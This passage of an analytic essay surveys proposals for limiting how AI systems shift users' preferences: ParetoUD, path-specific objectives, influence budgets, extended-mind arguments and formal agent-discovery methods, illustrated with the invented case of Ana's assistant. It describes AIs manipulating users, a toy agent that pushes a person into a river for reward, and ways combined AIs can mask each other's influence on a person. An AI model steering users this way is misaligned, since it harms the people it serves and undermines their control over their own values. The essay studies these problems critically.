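Carroll and colleagues therefore propose ParetoUD, which permits influence if no version of the person loses by it. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, a property that a policy π has if

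EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

EUθ is the expected total score according to reward function θ, and θ is reachable if it could occur under some policy of the AI. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. The rule generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is good for them.

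Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD lets the AI push Taylor either way and breaks the tie arbitrarily. That may be fine for one person, but if the same assistant advises a million people like Taylor and always breaks the tie towards teaching, it changes the labour market.

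Usually some version of the person does object. The original Bob objects to conversion and the tired Diana objects to nudging, so ParetoUD leaves both of them alone. Kanwal and Tran criticise it for this, arguing that it would often recommend inaction in real situations. ParetoUD also becomes stricter as AI becomes more persuasive, because every additional self the AI could produce gets a veto, even one that only severe manipulation would bring about.

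ParetoUD also doesn't prevent every harm. It allows the AI to frighten the man who drinks too little. Whether he aims for two, three or four units, he would rather drink two than one, so all his possible selves approve. His new anxiety doesn't count against the plan, apparently because each reward function scores his drinking from one fixed state of mind, and none scores the change from calm to worried. Carroll and colleagues list this result as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that people in their model can't directly express a preference about being changed.

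### Removing the reward for changing someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an AI only on the reward that doesn't depend on the AI having changed the person.

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers decide which parts are delicate and estimate their natural course, meaning how they would have developed under some default action. They then compute the AI's reward as though the delicate parts had followed that course, whatever the AI did to them. The AI may still change Ana's preferences, but it gets no reward for doing so. In their causal diagrams, an AI can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the AI's action,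 through that thing, to its reward. Their method removes this incentive by cutting the arrows from the action to Ana's preferences.

In a toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. For a second agent, Farquhar and colleagues compute rewards as if the person were still on the path, which makes the short way worthless, so this agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short way. It can respond to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

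It also has no reason to pull the person out. Likewise, if designers treated all of Ana's beliefs as delicate, her assistant would gain nothing by correcting a mistake about her debts.

To estimate the natural course, designers can simulate how the person would develop under a default policy they trust. If they can't, they can use a rule for how people usually change, or hold the person's present state fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed users somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing them the same topics, even if its objective doesn't reward the change.

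The method therefore makes people safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since switching on the algorithm changed opinions within seven weeks, whether or not it was rewarded for changing them. Derek's ambition isn't stable. An AI could push him into poetry only to serve that ambition and change his values as a side effect.

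Another difficulty is that the natural course never happens. Experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step, so Ana's developer would need a model good enough to simulate how her year would otherwise have gone.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will change people and try to limit how much. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to several constraints. For example, it should not worsen the factual errors behind the person's preferences. It should also limit the conflict it causes between their immediate wants and deeper commitments, as when someone takes on extra work to support their family and ends up neglecting them. If it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

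The constraint most relevant to manipulation is bounded influence. It compares the person's preferences θ at time *t* under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(*t*) = d(Eπ[θₜ], Eπ₀[θₜ])

Here E is the expected value, and d measures the distance between the two sets of expected preferences. The system must keep Δ(*t*) under a cap at every step and the sum of all Δ(*t*) within a total budget.

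Ana's taste for weekend work rose from 30% to 37% in the first round of advice and to 41.6% in the second, on its way to 50%. If her baseline is 30%, she was 7 points from it after the first round and 11.6 after the second. A cap of 10 points would stop the assistant in the second round, even though her taste moved less in that round than in the first. Kanwal and Tran's formula limits how far she can be from her baseline at any one time, although they describe the cap as limiting the speed of change. To limit speed, a developer would have to cap the change from each step to the next.

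The budget has a similar quirk, because a lasting change uses up more of it at every step. A budget of 100 points would run out in Ana's seventh round, when her taste is moving by only half a point. Shifting her by 20 points for one round would use up the same amount as shifting her by 1 point for twenty rounds. This may be a sensible way to discourage lasting changes, but it means the budget doesn't measure how much she changed in total.

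Comparing averages can also miss influence. A system equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right could leave their expected preferences unchanged, and so use none of its budget. This would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the probabilities of every course the person's preferences could take.

Kanwal and Tran offer their formula as a starting point and leave the distance measure, limits and baseline open. For an educational system, the baseline might be what a human tutor would have done rather than inaction. They concede that inaction is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A budget lets an assistant do some good that one of Ana's possible selves would veto under ParetoUD, but it also allows a limited amount of harm.

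### The other AIs in the baseline

These baselines have a further problem for a coupled person, inferred here from their definitions. When a baseline assumes inaction, it assumes inaction only by the AI being designed, while other AIs continue to act on the person. The change that counts as "natural" can therefore already include AI influence.

Suppose Ana's social media feed is full of people who boast about working seven days a week, and would by itself move her taste for work from 30% to 50% over a year. The baseline for her shift assistant then rises to 50%. Natural-shifts reward would have the assistant serve the taste that the feed gave her. Constrained real-time reward would even forbid the assistant from pointing out what the feed was doing if that kept Ana at 30%, because she would then be away from her 50% baseline.

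Two AIs can also mask each other's influence. Suppose the feed and the assistant both push Ana towards work, and she ends up at 50% with either one or with both. Without the assistant she would still be at 50%, so by this test the assistant had no influence on her, and neither did the feed. Both comply with a ban on influence, even though together they moved her by 20 points. If their effects add up instead, ten systems that each stay within a 2-point cap could also move her by 20 points.

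A baseline can easily include an AI's influence without anyone noticing. In the clickbait example by Carroll and colleagues, "inaction" means showing ordinary news, because they expect that a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Studies of social media have used baselines including a chronological feed, random recommendations, no platform at all, and other recommender systems. On X, even the chronological feed included posts from accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm.

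A developer could instead use a baseline in which every AI is inactive from today. The feed's influence and the assistant's could then no longer mask each other. But Ana would still start from her present values, which past influence has already shaped, and the developer would have to predict how she would live for a year without AI, which she hasn't done recently. The comparison also wouldn't show how much the developer's own product had contributed, which is the only part the developer controls.

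For a path-specific objective to remove an assistant's incentive to change Ana, its baseline must be independent of what that assistant does, but it can include the influence of other AIs. Such a baseline doesn't establish that Ana should want an AI to serve the values it contains. An assistant with no incentive to manipulate her could still serve a taste that her feed created. If one company ran both the feed and the assistant, it could profit from that taste without giving the assistant any incentive to manipulate her.

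### Norms for the assistant's role

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Micah Carroll co-wrote, argues that preferences can't be the target for a system with a broad purpose, because they change and depend on context. It proposes that an AI should instead follow norms that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate and agree on them. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a narrower system would follow standards for its task.

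This would help with Ana, because we can apply a norm to the assistant's conduct without deciding which version of her is right. We usually judge a financial adviser by whether they were honest about the risks and disclosed any commission, not by which of the client's possible future selves they satisfied. Ana's assistant could follow similar rules whether her taste for weekend work is 30% or 50%.

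Roles can also distinguish cases that look the same mathematically, such as Bob's and Diana's. Carroll and colleagues point out that if converting Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right, any general objective that relies only on mathematical structure will get one of them wrong. The AIs' roles suggest an answer, because Diana's AI is a personal trainer, whose job includes encouraging tired people to exercise, while a recommender's job doesn't include turning people into conspiracy theorists.

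But the role of a general-purpose assistant is new, and its scope is less clear. Should Ana's assistant tell her that she works too much? A good friend probably would, while a good secretary might consider it none of their business.

The people who negotiate the answer will often use AI themselves, perhaps asking a chatbot to explain the options and draft their contributions. Judging by the writing experiments, this could change both their views and how strongly they seem to hold them. A bias in popular assistants would be especially awkward in a debate about how far assistants may steer their users, because the companies that make the assistants have a stake in the outcome.

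The circularity therefore returns, although a public negotiation has some protections that Ana lacks when she decides about a shift. It can include people who use different models or none, and people with opposing interests have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. Some relevant norms, such as not deceiving a client, are also much older than AI. Organisers could ask some groups to deliberate without AI and compare their conclusions with those of groups that used it, much as Schroeder and colleagues did with text labels. This would help show how current assistance affects the conclusions, but even in the groups without AI, some people might have formed their idea of a good assistant over years of using one.

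## Can an AI assistant be part of a person's mind?

A ban on influence, a budget for it and a norm for the assistant's role all assume that Ana's assistant influences her from outside. If the assistant were part of her mind, its advice about weekend shifts might be more like one of her own thoughts, and nobody tries to stop Ana's memory from influencing her decisions.

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that a mind can include objects outside the body. In its main example, two people hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.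 Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers rely on the parity principle, which says that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. In the video game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape would fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would count that as part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

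### Four conditions, applied to an assistant and a feed

Clark and Chalmers think only some of the things a person uses become part of their mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this condition is necessary.

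Ana asks her assistant about almost every weekend shift, so on that subject it is as constant as Otto's notebook. If she never asks it about politics, it isn't part of her political thinking. Short outages don't matter much, since Otto can't read his notebook in the shower either. But a company can also withdraw a model permanently. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. A recommender feed is less constant than an assistant because, although Ana may look at one every day, she doesn't consult it before she acts, except perhaps for a narrow task such as choosing what to watch.

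Easy access is harder to judge for an assistant than for a notebook. If the assistant has saved the date when Ana's rent is due, that date is there before she asks, like the address in Otto's notebook. But it composes its recommendation about Saturday only when she asks, and different wording might have produced a different recommendation, so it is hard to say that she already held that opinion. The Tetris argument fits this case better because it concerns a process and not a stored belief. The assistant could be part of how Ana works out her budget even if its conclusion wasn't in her mind yesterday. A feed mostly fails the test of easy access, since Ana can't look up what it has inferred about her.

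In Clark's later wording of automatic endorsement, which Adams and Aizawa quote in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, people should not usually give the information the critical scrutiny they would give another person's opinion. Ana comes close to this when she habitually follows the advice, as did the British writers who mostly left the AI's paragraph unedited. People don't endorse most posts in a feed, but they may accept the selection of posts without question. Most participants in the experiment that re-ranked posts on X noticed no effect on their experience.

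Only some of an assistant's contents meet the condition of past endorsement. The rent date meets it if Ana entered it herself, but a new recommendation doesn't, because she has never considered it before. Most of a social media feed doesn't meet it either. The accounts she chose to follow do, but on X the algorithm had first shown people some of the accounts they followed, so even conscious endorsement can result from AI influence.

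There is therefore a good case that the facts an assistant has saved about Ana are part of her mind, but its advice is part of her mind only if she need not have endorsed it in the past. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria for most people. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers recalls that the philosopher Ned Block likes to say their thesis was false when they wrote the paper and became true with smartphones.

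### A part of the mind or a tool it uses

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means treating a causal connection between two things as if it made one part of the other. A nerve, for example, controls a muscle without being part of it. Their criticism opens with a joke that a pencil thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that whether something belongs to a person's thinking depends on its own nature. In their view, thinking has to involve states that don't get their meaning from social convention, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook does.

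Clark answers in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that a single brain cell doesn't think either. What matters is whether the notebook belongs to a larger system that thinks, and it is hard to see how to tell which system a part belongs to without looking at its connections. Chalmers adds that the original argument rests on parity, not on coupling alone.

This seems a good answer to the charge of fallacy, but it leaves open how similar the outside process must be to the inside one. Adams and Aizawa think the difference is too great. They pointed out that brains could process language, recognise faces and drive cars, while consumer electronics couldn't. AI systems now do all three, so these examples no longer support their argument, though AI may do these things differently from brains.

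Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends a more conservative view called embedded cognition, on which minds depend heavily on tools and surroundings but don't contain them. Similarly, understanding the Nazi invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Rupert argues that we should keep the older boundary between the mind and its surroundings unless the extended view explains something better.

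Rupert also finds a dilemma in the four conditions. Anyone with a phone can easily get a listed number from directory assistance and accept it without question. If past endorsement isn't required, Otto already believes every listing in the directory, which is absurd. If it is required, the theory depends on a conscious act inside Otto's head, so the boundary between his head and the world regains its special status. An assistant makes the problem harder to avoid because it can answer questions on almost any subject, so Ana would "believe" a vast number of things she had never thought about. Chalmers would use the endorsement conditions to exclude most of these and accept the rest as surprising but true.

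Chalmers thinks the strongest objection is that the mind lies between perception and action. Otto has to see his notebook and Ana has to read her screen, whereas a circuit wired into the brain would bypass the senses. Chalmers doesn't think this settles the matter, because an entry in the notebook explains Otto's behaviour much as a belief would. People's intuitions about such cases differ, which is one reason to look for a formal test of where a decision-maker ends.

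### Assistants that do more than a notebook

Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, holds that humans naturally build thinking systems that incorporate non-biological resources, and treats current AI as part of that long history. But in a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark also says that the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" in such systems. That is plainly true of Otto and his notebook, but less clearly true of Ana and her assistant if the assistant checks her calendar, proposes a shift and drafts the message to her manager, and Ana only taps "send".

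*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) distinguishes systems that extend a person's thinking from systems that work autonomously. It defines a cognitive extender as an external element coupled to a person to enable or improve their thinking, such that removing it takes away all of the benefit, or more if the person's own skills have declined. Having a program translate a whole novel by itself is outsourcing. If a translator with some knowledge of both languages works through the text with the program, correcting its mistakes and learning where it fails, the program is an extender. By this standard, Ana's assistant might be part of her thinking while they discuss a shift, but not if she lets it accept shifts for her.

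Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, goes further and argues that an AI can become part of a person's cognition, including their preferences. For this to happen, the AI and the person must adapt to each other over at least six months, and the AI must take part in the person's decisions and handle new situations as the person would. Losing the AI must also hurt the person more than switching to an equivalent product would. A company could meet that last condition by making Ana's data hard to move.

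Zhao admits that changes in users might be a loss of skill rather than a merging of minds, and proposes testing whether the person and the AI together perform at least as well as the person once did alone. This test could work for budgeting, where we can count mistakes, but it is much less useful for deciding how much free time is worth, because there is no agreed way to score the answer.

Some psychologists describe AI as "System 0", a name that builds on the popular division of thinking into fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) uses it for recommenders, search engines and language models that filter information before a person becomes aware of it. Unlike a calculator, these systems are always running. Riva cites Clark and Chalmers's conditions to support treating them as part of human cognition, but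 it's hard to see how Ana could endorse a filter's choices when she never sees what it removed. System 0 seems more like an influence on her thinking than a part of it.

Riva proposes studying this influence by letting people get used to AI filtering and then withdrawing it. This would show which abilities had come to depend on ongoing assistance, though it would not remove the AI's past influence.

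### Can a value be stored outside the head?

Clark and Chalmers argue mostly about beliefs. In their story, Otto keeps the address in his notebook, but his desire to see the exhibition is in his head. They mention extended desire only in passing, suggesting that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold one of the customer's desires.

Suppose Otto writes in his notebook that he wants to keep Sundays for his sister, and he follows the entry whenever he reads it. By the parity principle, this looks like a desire stored on paper. But if a friend is in hospital one Sunday, Otto has to decide what the entry implies and how much it matters, because the notebook can't apply the value to a new situation. The notebook stores a reminder, and most of the value is still in Otto.

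An assistant can do some of the work of applying a value, which makes it a better candidate than a notebook for holding one. Ana could tell it once that she cares about time with friends, and it could apply this to every invitation and shift that comes up. But how it weighs a party against a shift at double pay depends on what she said and, in large part, on how a company trained it. Two companies' models could give her opposite advice based on the same sentence.

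The company can also change its contribution later. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, whose body is identical to Otto's but whose notebook mistakenly puts the museum on 51st Street. They conclude that Twin Otto believes the museum is there. Now suppose that an update on Tuesday makes Ana's assistant favour work slightly more, though nothing has changed in her head or in what she told it. If the assistant holds part of her values, we would have to say that she came to value work more overnight. Twin Otto will discover his mistake when he finds no museum on 51st Street, but Ana will work on Saturday, get paid, and may see no sign that anything went wrong.

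Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes information that someone else has inserted into his notebook, but leave the question open. A past-endorsement condition would imply that he does not. Whether or not the condition is right for beliefs, it seems worth keeping for values, because an update to her assistant that Ana has never considered would then change her surroundings and not what she cares about. The drawback, which Rupert identified, is that the boundary of her mind again depends on what happens in her head.

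The assistant may be part of Ana's mind even though it has an objective of its own. People have cravings that work against what they want on reflection, and we still regard those cravings as parts of them. But a company can profit from an assistant and adjust it every few months, and no company does that with a craving. If the assistant were part of Ana, the company would bear more responsibility. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. An update meant to keep Ana subscribed would then be closer to tampering with her memory than to redesigning a product.

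### The same trust makes Ana easier to steer

Automatic endorsement counts in favour of the assistant being part of Ana's mind, but it also makes her easier to steer. Suppose again that she follows advice at rate *f* and would work at rate *p* when left alone. If the assistant recommends work at rate *r*, she works at rate *fr* + (1 − *f*)*p*. Raising *r* by 20 percentage points raises the share of weekends she works by 20*f* points, which is 15 points if *f* is 75% and 20 if she always follows the advice. In this model, *f* measures both how automatically she accepts the advice and how much her behaviour changes when the advice does.

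Automatic trust is much riskier when somebody else can rewrite what a person trusts. Inga trusts her own memory too, so anyone who could rewrite it could send her to 51st Street, but almost nobody can. Otto is a little more exposed, because someone could take his notebook. The company that makes Ana's assistant can change it remotely for all its users at once, and may have commercial reasons to do so.

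A high rate of following advice doesn't prove that Ana is easy to steer, because she might reject bad advice. If she followed 95% of good advice and 30% of bad advice, and 5% of the advice was bad, she would still follow about 92% overall. To reject bad advice, however, she would have to examine each recommendation, which on Clark's wording counts against the assistant being part of her mind. Examining advice more carefully would protect her better, but it would also make the assistant more like another person whose opinion she considers.

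Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, offers a partial solution. Oliveira observes that Clark and Chalmers never directly address who should apply their conditions, or whether anyone has to reapply them later. An AI that qualifies at first may stop qualifying, because it is an active part of the system and may act on its own interpretation of what the person wants. Oliveira therefore adds a condition called maintainability, which requires that people remain able to re-evaluate the AI and end the coupling. Ana could then trust her assistant most of the time and check it periodically, for instance by working out her budget herself once a month.

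She would probably fail this condition now, because she has lost the habit of tracking her budget. That loss also helps the assistant meet Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender, since she would be worse off without the assistant than she was before she had it. Because she depends on the assistant, it looks more like part of her, but she is also less able to judge whether it should be.

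Values are also harder to check than facts. Ana can compare the assistant's arithmetic with her bank statement. But if a year of advice has helped change her taste for weekend work, she will judge that advice by her new taste.

### Aligning the person and the AI together

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that developers should align the combined human–AI system, not just the AI. When an AI influences what people see, how they compare their options and when they decide, a failure may lie in the combined system. Under their proposed remedy, cognitive co-regulation, people would keep responsibility for goals and value judgments, AI would contribute abilities such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, and each would constrain the other. Designers might require the AI to justify its claims, signal uncertainty and use diverse sources. The researchers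 acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework.

Studying the whole system could reveal problems that testing the assistant alone would miss, such as reasonable weekly advice that gradually leaves Ana unable to manage without it. But developers still need to know what the system should be aligned with. They can ask whether a separate assistant serves Ana's values, but if she and the assistant form one system, agreement between them is weak evidence that it does, because its earlier advice may have produced that agreement. Leaving value judgments to Ana doesn't solve this either, because System 0, which Gutoreva and colleagues themselves draw on, describes AI influence that begins before she deliberates.

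One of their proposed measures has a related weakness. It gauges how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much knowing one's decisions reduces uncertainty about the other's. Zhao uses mutual information for a similar purpose. With *f* at 75% and *p* at 30%, an assistant that chose its advice by coin flip would share about 0.47 bits with Ana's choices, out of a possible 1. An assistant that always recommended work would share none, because advice that never varies carries no information about what she does. Yet it would move her choices further from those she would make alone than the coin-flipping assistant would. The measure is also symmetrical, so it can't show whether Ana is copying her assistant or the assistant is copying her. The researchers' alternative, measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions,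 would detect her compliance but still wouldn't show which of them was influencing the other.

Who designs the co-regulation also matters. *Instrumental succession* says that humans and AI are already merging, and that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms through their commercial and technical decisions. If that is right, many of the people who decide how Ana and her assistant should constrain each other will work for the company that sells her the assistant.

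## Can a formal method find where the decision-maker ends?

A formal method might do better than intuition at settling whether Ana's assistant is part of her. Given a detailed description of Ana, the assistant and their surroundings, it would calculate which of these make up the decision-maker. A learner could then infer that decision-maker's values. Researchers have developed several methods for recognising a decision-maker in a physical system, but most need somebody to specify at least part of the boundary first.

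### From a brain to a decision algorithm

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI proposal starts from causal models of the world and of each brain in it. These models specify how each state leads to later ones, including in situations that never arise.

The code then looks for the decision algorithm that each brain carries out. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the conditions. First, the algorithm must match the brain's causal structure. Suppose a pattern of activity in Ana's brain corresponds to believing that her rent is due on Friday. Whatever that pattern causes next in her brain must correspond to whatever that belief leads to in the algorithm.

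Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku adds further conditions. The algorithm should describe the brain's workings much more briefly than a neuron-by-neuron account would. Its beliefs should be consistent, its choices should serve its preferences, and it should explain as much of the brain as possible. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* calls part of this "charity". If two accounts of Ana fit equally well, the code selects the one in which she makes more sense.

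Next the code assigns meanings. The simplest mental contents are sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence. Ku builds all other contents from these using logic and causation, so Ana's idea of her assistant might be "the cause of these sensations", plus many more details. The resulting algorithm also contains Ana's standards for deciding what to value, which Ku uses in a later step.

Measuring compression exactly requires Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, and no program can compute that length in general. Ku would replace Kolmogorov complexity with an approximation and believes the rest is computable in principle, though extremely slow.

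Whoever gives the code Ana's brain as a separate object has already decided that the decision-maker ends at her skull. When "take the shift" appears on her screen, the message counts as sense data. The code could compute that she trusts the message and why, but it has no step that tests whether the assistant is also part of the decision-maker.

A commenter raised a related objection under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021). To know what a simple thermostat is for, we need to know whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter argued that a desire's role likewise depends on the world outside the head. Ku replied that processes inside the brain determine what a thought is about, because people refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes their sensations. That would explain how a brain can have thoughts about the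 world without the world being part of the brain. But someone could accept Ku's account of meaning and still ask why all the reasoning has to happen in the brain, when Ana's assistant now does some of her reasoning about money.

### Supplying the brain and the assistant together

Ku's code needs a causal model, which could cover Ana's brain and her assistant together. The recommendation would then be an intermediate state, like a thought, instead of sense data. The calendar entries and bank records that the assistant reads would become part of the pair's sense data. The code would search for one set of beliefs and preferences that explains both the recommendation and Ana's response to it.

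If Ana and the assistant want similar things, the method might find a single algorithm for the pair. But suppose the company trained the assistant to favour work, while Ana alone would rather rest. An algorithm that included both preferences would be inconsistent, and Ku's conditions count against inconsistency. Since Ana follows the advice 75% of the time, the method might instead assign the pair a preference for work and treat her resistance as noise. It would then assign different values to the same brain depending on what else was included in the input.

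The difference would grow when the code combined people's values. Ku does this with a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking. The assistant's leaning towards work would then count once for each user supplied as a pair with the assistant.

We can't use Ku's conditions as they stand to choose between the brain and the pair, because the conditions rank algorithms for an object we have already specified. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that physics doesn't settle such choices either. In Percy's example, a blind person types a maths question into a laptop, and a robot reads it from the screen, works it out and speaks the answer. We could say that the laptop's algorithm ends at the screen, but for the user the relevant algorithm ends with the spoken answer, and the chain of causes continues unbroken across both boundaries.

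Percy writes about consciousness, which shouldn't depend on where an observer draws a boundary. For other purposes, observers can often choose the boundary that suits their question. The developers of a value learner could do this too, but they would need a reason for their choice. One possible reason is that the right boundary gives the shortest description.

### Can compression draw the line?

We can test this on the invented record of Ana's weekends. In an efficient code, an event with probability *q* takes log₂(1/*q*) bits to record, so predictable choices are cheap. If Ana works with probability *q*, the average cost per choice is

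H(*q*) = *q* log₂(1/*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1/(1 − *q*)).

When the assistant always recommends work, Ana works on 82.5% of weekends. Under the account "Ana likes shifts", encoding each choice then takes H(0.825), or about 0.67 bits. The account "Ana follows advice 75% of the time and otherwise mostly rests" takes the same number of bits per choice, because it also predicts 82.5%. But stating the second account requires an extra number, so the first account, which is false, gives the shorter description overall.

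If the assistant flips a coin to choose its advice, Ana works on 45% of weekends. An account of her choices now needs about 0.99 bits per choice without the advice and about 0.53 with it, because she works on 82.5% of weekends after one recommendation and 7.5% after the other. Over 100 choices, including the advice saves about 47 bits. By a common rule of thumb, an extra number in a model adds ½ log₂(*n*) bits for *n* observations, or about 3 bits here, so the saving easily covers it and leaves plenty of bits to describe how Ana uses advice.

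The richer account saves fewer bits when the assistant's advice varies less. If the assistant recommended rest on one weekend in ten, the richer account would save about 17 bits per 100 choices. At one weekend in fifty, it would save about 4, barely enough to offset the bits needed to state the extra number.

Unvarying advice wouldn't cause the same error in Ku's method, because the method covers how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, including a recommendation to rest that Ana never received. It also uses what happens inside her brain, so it might distinguish weighing up the pay from simply doing as the assistant says. A company's logs contain only the assistant's recommendations and what Ana did next.

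But even with perfect data, compression wouldn't identify the boundary of the decision-maker. The 47 bits show that the advice affects Ana, but an outside influence can affect her as much as a part of her mind can. Suppose her bills are high half the time and low the other half, and the assistant recommends work when they are high and rest when they are low. We can describe Ana as someone who listens to an assistant, or describe Ana and the assistant as one decision-maker who tends to work when bills are high. Both descriptions need 0.53 bits per choice, but the second is slightly shorter because it doesn't have to mention the advice.

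When a coin flip decides the assistant's advice, putting the assistant inside the boundary adds 1 bit a week, because we then have to account for its advice as well as Ana's choices. The narrower boundary gives a shorter description only because it leaves the advice unexplained. When both descriptions cover the same events, both take 1.53 bits. Compression can reveal that one thing depends on another, but it saves the same number of bits wherever we draw the boundary.

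### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two other objections to an earlier definition of agents based on compression. First, when a system has only two options, its behaviour is already so simple to describe that there may be nothing to compress. Second, compression considers only what a system actually does, not what it would do if its circumstances changed. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, and its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

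They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with 90% probability and otherwise in the left-hand one. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The mouse's best choice is to go right. Suppose we then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it passes the test.

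A further step shows what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. But the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is even when getting the cheese has no further effects, so the algorithm identifies cheese as the mouse's goal. Given enough experiments of this kind and some assumptions, such as that agents choose optimally, the algorithm can find which variables are decisions and which are goals, even if no one specifies in advance who the agents are.

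An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy no longer adapts once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

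### Ana, her assistant and the pair

To apply the test to Ana, suppose her employer tells her in advance that it will stop paying for weekend shifts. She would never choose an unpaid shift on her own, but the assistant doesn't know about the change and keeps recommending work. Because she still follows 75% of its advice, her rate of working falls only from 82.5% to 75%. Her policy has changed, so the test counts her as an agent, just as it would if she stopped working altogether.

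If Ana followed every recommendation, the change in pay would affect her choices only once the assistant learned of it. She would then resemble the actor in an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in this system, an actor that aims for a high rating and a critic that aims for accurate predictions. If the effects of actions change, the critic changes its ratings, and the actor changes its behaviour in response to them.

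Yet the whole system seems to pursue reward, although neither part aims at it. If we leave the critic out of the model and look only at actions and their results, the algorithm finds one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the missing justification by showing that a simple model of a group as one agent is valid if it faithfully captures the causal relationships in the detailed one. By this standard, Ana and her assistant are one agent if a single goal correctly predicts what they do together, including how they would respond to changes in her pay or her bills.

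The assistant by itself is harder to classify than a thermostat. Even after its training ends, it can read a message saying that weekend shifts are unpaid and start recommending rest. Because it adapts to that change, it passes the test on its own. But it would not respond to some other changes. Suppose users who hear "take the weekend off" become more likely to renew their subscriptions. The present assistant might keep giving the same advice, while the company trains the next version to recommend rest more often. In that case, the agent that aims for renewals includes the company's training process.

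Wherever we draw the boundary, the test for goals could help show whether that company wants Ana to be satisfied or only wants her to renew. We can't tell from ordinary data, because satisfied users usually renew. Suppose all users had paid for five years in advance, so that their satisfaction no longer affected renewals in the short term. If new versions of the assistant then stopped adapting to what satisfies users, we could conclude that the company had wanted satisfaction only as a means to renewals.

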